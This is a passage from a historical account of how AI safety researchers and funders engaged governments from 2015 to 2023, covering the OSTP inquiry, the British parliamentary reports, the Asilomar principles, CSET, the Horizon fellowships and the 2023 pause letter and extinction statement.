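That September FLI and CSER took their speakers to Policy Exchange, a British think tank with close links to the Conservative Party, then in government. Russell's contribution, printed in FLI's *Policy Exchange* (2015), treated near and distant risks differently. Defence experts already considered weapons that choose their own targets feasible, and he cited an open letter from AI researchers demanding a total ban on them. For superintelligence, which he thought was several conceptual breakthroughs away, he asked only for "much more technical research".

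A month later Bostrom spoke at a United Nations side event on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which included a briefing on AI. Georgia's mission and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, had organised the event. It was a smaller occasion than the address to the 70th General Assembly that Sandberg describes. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) records 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

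Bostrom told a UN meeting that the biggest existential risks are man-made, as Beckstead and Ord had said in 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). UNICRI's officials had a narrower concern, that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver CBRN materials. They said a new UNICRI programme would study the security implications of AI and robotics. The meeting gave Bostrom an audience of diplomats, but it produced no commitment from any state.

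### The White House in 2016

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, ran the first large official inquiry. In 2016 it held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments on the same subjects. It received 161 responses (White House, 2016).

MIRI sent one of them and published the text. Its staff opened with safety and control. They told the OSTP that experts largely agreed AI would eventually surpass human reasoning but disagreed widely about when, and about what such systems would look like. Other respondents wanted the subject left out. Daniel Castro and Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, urged officials not to succumb to "alarmist narratives" about an existential threat, in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology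 Policy* (Castro and New, 2016).

In the final report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October, officials recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they might bring. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising". But the officials also wrote that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", a line highlighted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). They expected general AI to be at least decades away. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, quoted by Robohub, saying that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about a singularity.

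The officials combined the two positions on the grounds that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified. They argued that the best preparation was to deal with present problems of safety, security and privacy while paying for research. This is sensible if a government can act quickly once danger becomes clear, but the applicants for the Oxford and Cambridge centre had denied that it could, because they thought some safety measures would need decades of preparation. The report did not settle the disagreement. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) that the report compared AI to advances in mobile computing when the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain.

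Four weeks after publication, Donald Trump won the presidential election. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that his administration dropped the effort and concentrated on military AI and cybersecurity. The community had made its case to officials who would soon leave office, and it had no allies in Congress to continue the work.

### Two inquiries in the British Parliament

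The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, on the same day as the White House. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI was among the committee's witnesses. The committee thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules, but said scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to draw up principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed.

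The government did not set up that commission, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with a similar purpose but no power to stop or inspect anything. *Activism by the AI Community* credits "the AI community" with proposing and arguing for the centre. That phrase covers far more people than the safety community, and the Royal Society and the British Academy had also called for a new body to oversee the use of data. Safety researchers can claim some credit for the centre, but probably not much.

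The House of Lords appointed a special committee on AI in 2017 and heard from many people, including Bostrom. Its report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (April 2018), dealt mainly with "narrow" systems built for particular tasks and covered AGI only briefly. The committee rejected general AI regulation at that stage and suggested five principles for a voluntary code. One was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The committee also warned that criminals could misuse well-meant research, and asked the government to hold a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019, but no such summit took place by then.

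In both countries, legislators and officials accepted modest requests, such as further research, principles and an advisory body, but set AGI aside as too remote. The community's witnesses had given them little reason to do otherwise, having rarely asked for anything that would bind a company.

### The Asilomar principles and California

In January 2017 FLI brought researchers together again, this time at Asilomar in California, where Horvitz's panel had met in 2009. Participants drafted a list of principles for AI and kept those that at least 90% of them supported. The 23 survivors fell under three headings: research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Some were uncontroversial, such as calls for privacy and for healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers. Others went well beyond the 2015 letter:

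- Teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- People should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.
- Systems that can improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.
- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity.

Several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and over a dozen other groups later published their own, according to *Activism by the AI Community*. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI company. In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles without a dissenting vote, through a resolution introduced by Kevin Kiley, a Republican state assembly member.

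The endorsement was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and is not a law. It provided no money, gave no agency a task and put no duty on any developer. The principles also did not define "strict" control, specify who would judge whether a company had cut corners, or set a penalty. Legislators could support all of them without committing to anything, which probably explains the unanimous vote.

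Seth Baum explained how such statements might work anyway in a 2017 paper, summarised by Everitt and colleagues. He feared that regulation would lead AI researchers to look for ways around it, so he preferred measures that make them want to build safe systems. One was to have researchers declare publicly that they care about safety and to remind them when they fall short, since people dislike contradicting themselves. On this view, researchers who endorsed the principles could later be reminded of that commitment.

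For that to work, someone with some hold over the company has to do the reminding. Google's staff are an example. In 2018, about 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department. Google then said it would not renew the contract and published its own AI principles. *Activism by the AI Community* attributes much of this kind of success to the scarcity of AI specialists, whose employers could not easily replace them. Nobody had comparable power to enforce the Asilomar principle against racing. The Asilomar principles did give politicians of both parties an early occasion to endorse a text that mentioned existential risk. This helped make the concern respectable, but there is no sign that it changed what any developer did.

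### Oxford's governance group

Bostrom and his colleagues had meanwhile concluded that even a complete technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make sure that developers used it. According to Sandberg, this is why FHI made governance a second focus alongside technical safety. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to establish its Governance of AI Program.

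FHI researchers Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between them, and a disaster at 0.

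Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and that the leader is ahead by an amount *d*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower.
2. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
3. The follower therefore holds back only if *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* can be at most *d* ÷ *e*.

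| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Hostility (*e*) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | Any above 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both teams know how to build a safe system, and in most of these cases neither does so fully. A larger lead or less hostility between the teams reduces the danger, and both are political matters. The model also implies that sharing information between teams can raise the danger, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to take risks. Everitt and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. Real races have several prizes and partial disasters, so the percentages mean little. Still, the model explains why people who had spent years on technical safety hired a political scientist.

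The programme's early papers were broad. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming this century. To avoid choosing between political ideologies, they looked for changes that would make sense from many starting points. For example, special features of a world with superintelligence might be a reason to give economic equality more weight, or to think of it differently, however much weight a person gives it now. They compared these changes to a "vector field", a map with an arrow at every point showing which way to move.

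They recommended more effort to prevent AI from destroying humanity. They also recommended stronger means of global coordination, in case competing developers neglected safety or someone invented a cheap weapon capable of killing everyone. Because they proposed general directions for policy, they could address both socialists and libertarians in the same paper. The drawback was that they didn't specify how far policy should go in each direction. They acknowledged that concrete policies would need further work, and the paper was not detailed enough for a minister to draft a bill from it.

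Other work was easier for officials to use. In a 2018 study of China's AI plans, Jeffrey Ding corrected several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. Dafoe published a research agenda for the new field the same year, and he also briefed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Money was no longer a serious constraint for FHI. Sandberg records grants from Open Philanthropy of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second about 19 times the institute's 2014 budget. The university's hiring rules now limited FHI more than money did, and much of the second grant went unspent.

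### The report on malicious uses

The group's best-known early publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), covered deliberate misuse of AI rather than runaway AI. It grew out of a workshop that FHI organised in 2017, and its contributors came from 14 organisations. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led it. The contributors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who later helped build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

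*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over about the next five years. It forecast that existing attacks would become cheaper and therefore more common, that new kinds of attack would become possible, and that attacks would be better targeted and harder to trace. Its examples included personalised phishing messages written by machine, swarms of small drones, and faked video used for propaganda.

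*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made recommendations to researchers as well as governments. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical experts, and researchers to consider how others might misuse their results. It advised both groups to borrow good practice from fields such as computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. It also suggested that researchers might sometimes assess the risks of a paper before publishing it. This was controversial among AI researchers, who were proud of their field's openness.

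This report described crimes that already had victims and that police and security agencies already had a duty to prevent, so officials could see its point without believing in superintelligence. That made it a far better way to introduce the community to government than anything the community had written about AGI. Its weakness was that it again asked for consultation and study, and proposed no rule that a legislature could vote on.

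### Acting early or waiting

The caution in all these texts was partly deliberate. Many people who took the risks seriously thought pressing for regulation would be a mistake, for three main reasons.

The basic questions were still unsettled. MIRI had told the White House that experts disagreed about what advanced systems would look like. A rule designed in 2016 around game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have failed to cover the language models that came later.

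Early rules may also last, because once a law defines its subject and creates an agency, companies adapt to it and then resist changes. A poor first law might use up political attention and make a better one harder to pass. Open Philanthropy listed "counterproductive regulation" as a risk of its 2015 grant, though it expected the research it funded to make such regulation less likely on balance.

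The third reason was fear of needless polarisation. The community had only just won over mainstream AI scientists, and a campaign for restrictions could have turned them into opponents. Castro and New's submission showed how readily critics would dismiss concerns about existential risk as scaremongering. If a political party adopted either side's view, expert evidence would count for less.

People with no particular interest in catastrophic risk said much the same. The economist Andrew McAfee, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, thought it "way too early for explicit AI policy", and Hassabis told the BBC that it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson (2016) quoted both men in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* and argued against them.

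They replied first that AI was no longer at an early stage, since it already ran search engines, advertising and navigation for billions of people. They also argued that opponents had confused policy with restriction. Governments were funding AI research, licensing driverless cars and deciding who could patent an algorithm, so a patchwork of AI policy already existed. In their view, the choice was whether to govern AI with expert knowledge.

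Brundage and Bryson then proposed ways to improve a government's judgement before it faced hard decisions. They wanted a Federal AI and Robotics Commission to collect expertise, noting that the US transport department had needed NASA's help to investigate the software in Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate on their own. They also wanted faster hiring at competitive salaries, public money for research on controlling advanced systems, and regular planning for several possible futures, including one in which AI matches human intelligence.

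In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked how anyone could regulate something before knowing what it was. Musk answered that a regulator's first job would be to find out.

That answer and Brundage and Bryson's list suggest the best way to resolve the argument. The three reasons for waiting are good reasons not to write detailed rules for AGI, which nobody in 2016 could have written well. But they are weak reasons to delay hiring experts, funding safety research or requiring companies to report what they are building, since a government would learn from such steps and could easily reverse them. Waiting was also risky. Everitt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in AI was doubling every three to four months, or growing eight- to sixteenfold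 a year. At that rate, a government that began recruiting only when the danger was obvious would start far behind. By 2018 the community had made the case for preparation but had put little organised effort into persuading governments.

In May 2018 Everitt and colleagues concluded that public policy on AGI arguably "does not exist". Governments did have policies on AI in general, mostly research funding and early discussion of ethics. The European Union and its industrial partners had committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics, and were consulting on who should pay when a robot causes damage. China had announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. Politicians were increasingly describing AI as a race, which the safety community had warned against.

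## 2019 to 2022: think tanks and paid fellows inside government

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. The grant was large by the foundation's standards at the time. It paid for CSET to study AI and brief officials, not to campaign for any particular law. Open Philanthropy hoped this would help officials make better decisions about whether and how to regulate AI.

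### Advice before laws

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly call for government action. A funding decision or a regulation could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. A donor therefore couldn't sensibly pick a law in advance, but it could improve the advice that officials would get later. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had worked on MIRI's 2013 study of how policymakers might handle AGI.

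Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials tended to treat technological superiority as if it were the same thing as security, as Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had argued in *Technology Roulette*. Having the best technology does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system and cannot be found in any one part of it. His example was the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy worried about arms races, and about a country striking first because it feared losing its weapons. It thought that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse, and that well-advised officials might be more careful.

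Open Philanthropy listed several reservations about its own grant to CSET. It thought the risks of advanced AI were poorly understood, so it might be too early to give useful advice. By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET could also bring on regulation too soon, which might do harm. The same fear had made many people in the community cautious before 2018. Open Philanthropy also said it would have to reconsider its support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left.

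Matheny had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Four of the seven other founding staff described with the grant had held national security posts in government. One of them, William Hannas, had been the lead specialist on Chinese science and technology in the CIA's open-source branch. Only Helen Toner had a clear background in the AI safety community. She had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's governance group.

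The Pentagon would already take these people seriously. Bostrom's group had needed years to get a chapter into a British government report, whereas CSET's staff could start with their former colleagues. But CSET's agenda also had to interest those colleagues. Its first stated goal was to assess technology in the countries that concerned US policymakers, and it also planned to train people for important policy jobs.

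### From CSET to the White House and RAND

The training goal produced results within two years. In 2021 the Biden administration hired Matheny, and CSET listed his three White House titles, all concerned with technology and national security. CSET also reported that Tarun Chhabra, one of its senior fellows, became senior director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, another founding member, became a director at the National Security Council and later the White House special adviser on AI. He held the adviser post when he spoke at the event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

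Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.92 million over three years that August, after Matheny had left. CSET put the August grant at $42 million, but with either figure Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET total just over $100 million.

Matheny next moved to the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger research organisation that does most of its work for the US government. He became its president in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Open Philanthropy made the first of its AI gifts to RAND under him nine months later. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed.

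| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2024 (three gifts) | RAND | $13.5 million |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million |
| Total | | $133.92 million |

Unusually, Matheny could spend the RAND gifts at his own discretion, as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* notes of the largest one. He divided that money between the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a fund for work on emerging technology. The gifts totalled $32 million, which was small for an organisation with yearly revenue in the hundreds of millions, but RAND's government clients normally decide what its researchers study, and this money let Matheny choose.

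The policy most often linked to this group is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the policy's main architects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. He had reason to stress his employees' importance, so his statement is better evidence that RAND had access than that it changed the outcome.

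Export controls also fit awkwardly with the case for founding CSET. Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to worry less about staying ahead, but the best-known policy of CSET's former staff was meant to keep America ahead. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a partial defence of the controls. In that model, a leader can maintain more safety when its advantage grows, but less when hostility rises. If an export ban doubles the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubles hostility from 0.5 to 1, the highest safety the leader can maintain stays at 0.4. Whether the controls made anyone safer therefore depends partly on how China responded, which can't be predicted from the model.

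### Britain's smaller version

The British effort cost far less and began in Parliament. In 2017 students at Cambridge, some of them effective altruists, helped MPs and peers set up an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are informal clubs open to any MP or peer. They can hold meetings and publish reports but have no legal powers, and outside organisations usually run their offices, as CSER did for this one at first. The group held events on catastrophic risks and supported a bill by Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, that would have made public bodies consider future generations but never became law.

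Angus Mercer, a former civil servant, and Sophie Dannreuther started a think tank in 2019 that became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its main early publication was *Future Proof* (2021), which they wrote with Toby Ord and a group of specialists. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord had estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. *Future Proof* proposed that the government appoint a chief risk officer. On AI, its proposals included bringing more technical experts into government and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

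Some researchers joined government on secondment, meaning that their organisation lent them to a department for a fixed period. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Oxford's governance group, worked in the Cabinet Office on secondment. A secondment needs no new programme and little money, but it works only where a department already wants the help.

Ministers and peers soon took up some of these ideas. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, in sharp contrast to the White House's position in 2016. That December a House of Lords committee on risk planning, whose members included CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, recommended a government chief risk officer. The government created a Head of Resilience instead. The community's influence on these decisions is hard to judge,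 because the COVID-19 pandemic had just given departments their own reasons to prepare for disasters.

### How a policy fellowship works

In Washington, the community's funders built a permanent route into government for people with no policy background. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, helped launch CSET and hire its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to run a trial fellowship, with Zwetsloot in charge. All 15 finalists in the first round found a placement. He then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 to run the programme independently.

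Horizon's terms for 2027, described in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), divide the decisions between three parties:

1. Horizon selects the fellows. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. They need expertise in a technology but no experience of policy.
2. Horizon trains them part-time from January to March. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, mostly online, and finish with a weekend in Washington.
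3. The fellow decides which offices to approach, and each office decides whether to accept. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews. Almost every fellow finds a place.
4. Horizon pays the fellow, and the host office supervises and directs the work. Placements last a year, or six months for junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks. Fellows can apply to renew for a second term.

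A mid-level fellow receives a salary of $130,000, $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. This adds up to as much as $153,000 in the first year, and the host gets a full-time specialist without paying any of it. The equivalent package Open Philanthropy advertised in 2022 came to $126,000.

Fellows can do almost anything ordinary staff do. In Congress this includes drafting bills, preparing for hearings and building coalitions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. In the executive branch, fellows edit policy documents, brief senior officials and coordinate with other agencies. Think tank fellows may publish under their own names. Horizon says it never sets the agenda.

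The ethics rules depend on the office. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to take on staff paid by a nonprofit. Conflict-of-interest law generally bars these staff from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. In Congress, the Senate requires outside staff who work full-time for more than 90 days in a year to accept its code of conduct in writing. Under the House's ethics manual, members should not give a privately paid fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

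These rules mainly cover financial interests. A foundation that fears human extinction does not profit from a law meant to prevent it, so a fellow it pays can usually help write that law without breaking the rules. Critics and defenders of the programme therefore disagree about a case the rules hardly address, in which a sponsor has strong opinions on policy but no direct financial stake.

A sponsor's opinions could most easily affect the choice of fellows. In 2022 Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and suggested that they read articles by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit from the effective altruism movement. Fellows also needed Open Philanthropy's agreement to stay for a second term. People chosen this way would give catastrophic risk more attention than the average congressional aide does, even without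 instructions. The 2026 terms call for technical expertise and a wish to solve hard policy problems, and do not mention long-term impacts.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in *Fortune*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then leading the Senate's work on AI with majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

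Critics cited by Politico said that talk of extinction diverted Congress from harms AI was already causing, and that the rules the network favoured would protect the leading companies. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to those companies. The foundation had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

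Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular outcomes. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some fellows were auditing AI tools for fairness or working on technology infrastructure in Africa, and that another had helped run the government's free COVID-19 test programme. He said of fellows from AI companies that some former employees were among the companies' sharper critics.

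His examples show that not all fellows worked on extinction risk, but he chose the examples himself. Politico's list of offices has a different weakness, because it shows where fellows worked but not what they changed. A fairer test would compare the bills and hearings of offices with a fellow to those of similar offices without one. Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy wielded influence "covertly" is overstated, because the foundation had advertised the fellowship and published its grants. But a citizen reading a senator's bill would have had no easy way to learn who had paid the person drafting it.

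The charge of favouring large companies concerned licensing. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and would exempt start-ups and independent researchers with less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House, thought that any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would give an advantage to the companies already in the lead.

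Both could be right, because they had different competitors in mind. A start-up selling a small model would not need a licence and would gain slightly because licensing raised its larger rivals' costs. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one, and would spend a larger share of its budget on the paperwork than OpenAI would. Licensing could therefore cost the leading companies money and still protect them from their most threatening rivals. That is a serious objection to a badly designed licence, but it does not show that the people who proposed licensing wanted this result.

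AI companies were paying for congressional staff too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run fellowships in Congress for decades, placed six AI specialists there with money from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. All five companies sold AI products or the chips that run them, so they had a direct financial interest in the laws Congress was considering. Like Horizon, the association was an intermediary between the donors and the fellows, and anyone who thinks that is enough protection in one case should probably accept it in the other.

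### Chip exports and a Republican Washington

By late 2025 the dispute had moved from extinction risk to export controls on chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that Horizon's own profiles of its fellows mentioned the controls. One fellow had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

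The newspaper's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Banks and many other Republicans had their own reasons to be tough on China, so his bill is weak evidence of a fellow's influence. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

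Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. His description fits the company-funded fellows better than it fits Horizon's. Horizon answered that its donors, like its fellows, spanned the political spectrum. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Good Ventures alone gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Relying so heavily on one donor makes a promise of independence harder for outsiders to trust.

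Chhabra's later career gave critics a stronger case than the fellows did. After leaving the White House he joined Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he defended export controls on its behalf, calling hardware America's advantage "for the next several years". He may well have believed this throughout, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in a policy he had helped to oversee in government. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, but the administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports. This suggests that a policy can be fragile when it depends on officials' decisions rather than a law.

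Horizon meanwhile built more ties with Republicans. By the Washington Examiner's count, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. According to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), Horizon ran a policy workshop that year with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and many past participants had gone on to the two organisations' programmes, including a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

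Horizon was also recruiting for the executive branch while the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised in 2026, sought experienced people who could start work on AI security in federal offices as soon as possible, because the government was short of staff who understood AI. By then Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and over 90% of the alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a lasting solution and that the government needed permanent experts.

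## 2023 and 2024: extinction warnings, summits and government testing institutes

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users by the end of January 2023. Ministers who had known AI only from briefings could now try it themselves. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that passed a simulated US bar exam.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

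Eight days after GPT-4 came out, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI's 2015 open letter had contained no requests to governments. The new one called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning.

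Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die. The ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two co-authors, also objected to the letter. They argued that the danger came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from it.

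On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter. The statement proposed no policies, so they could support it without changing anything at their companies.

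### What the warnings changed

No developer paused. In April, Altman criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail. In May, he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to start within six months, but there is no evidence that the letter altered OpenAI's schedule.

The effect on politicians is better documented, since several of them referred to the warnings in public.

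| Date in 2023 | Event | Documented link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a world summit on AI | They were responding to the pause letter |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million AI taskforce | None |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | None, though their joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
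| Late May | Sunak says the government is looking "very carefully" at the issue | He was reacting to the extinction statement |
| 12 June | UN Secretary-General António Guterres urges governments to take the warnings seriously | He cited experts who compared AI to nuclear war |
| 13 September | European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gives her annual address | She quoted the extinction statement |

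The table shows that leaders had read the warnings and found them useful to quote, but not that they would have done less without them. The British government announced its taskforce five weeks before the extinction statement, as a way to help the country build and adopt AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, traces the later testing institute to Sunak's meeting with the three company heads. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". By his account, then, private conversations with developers mattered a lot. Within six days of the meeting, the three company heads had also become signatories of the extinction statement, so it is hard to separate the companies' influence from the community's.

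A clearer sign came in June, when Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had argued in a *Financial Times* essay that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI". He shared the community's main worry and turned the taskforce towards safety, though the community had not created it.

President Biden's motives are even harder to reconstruct. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about.

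### Hearings and promises in Washington

Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May 2023. On 16 May Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer then held nine closed forums on AI. Malo Bourgon spoke at the December forum on "doomsday scenarios" as chief executive of MIRI, which ten years earlier had left most contact with policymakers to other groups.

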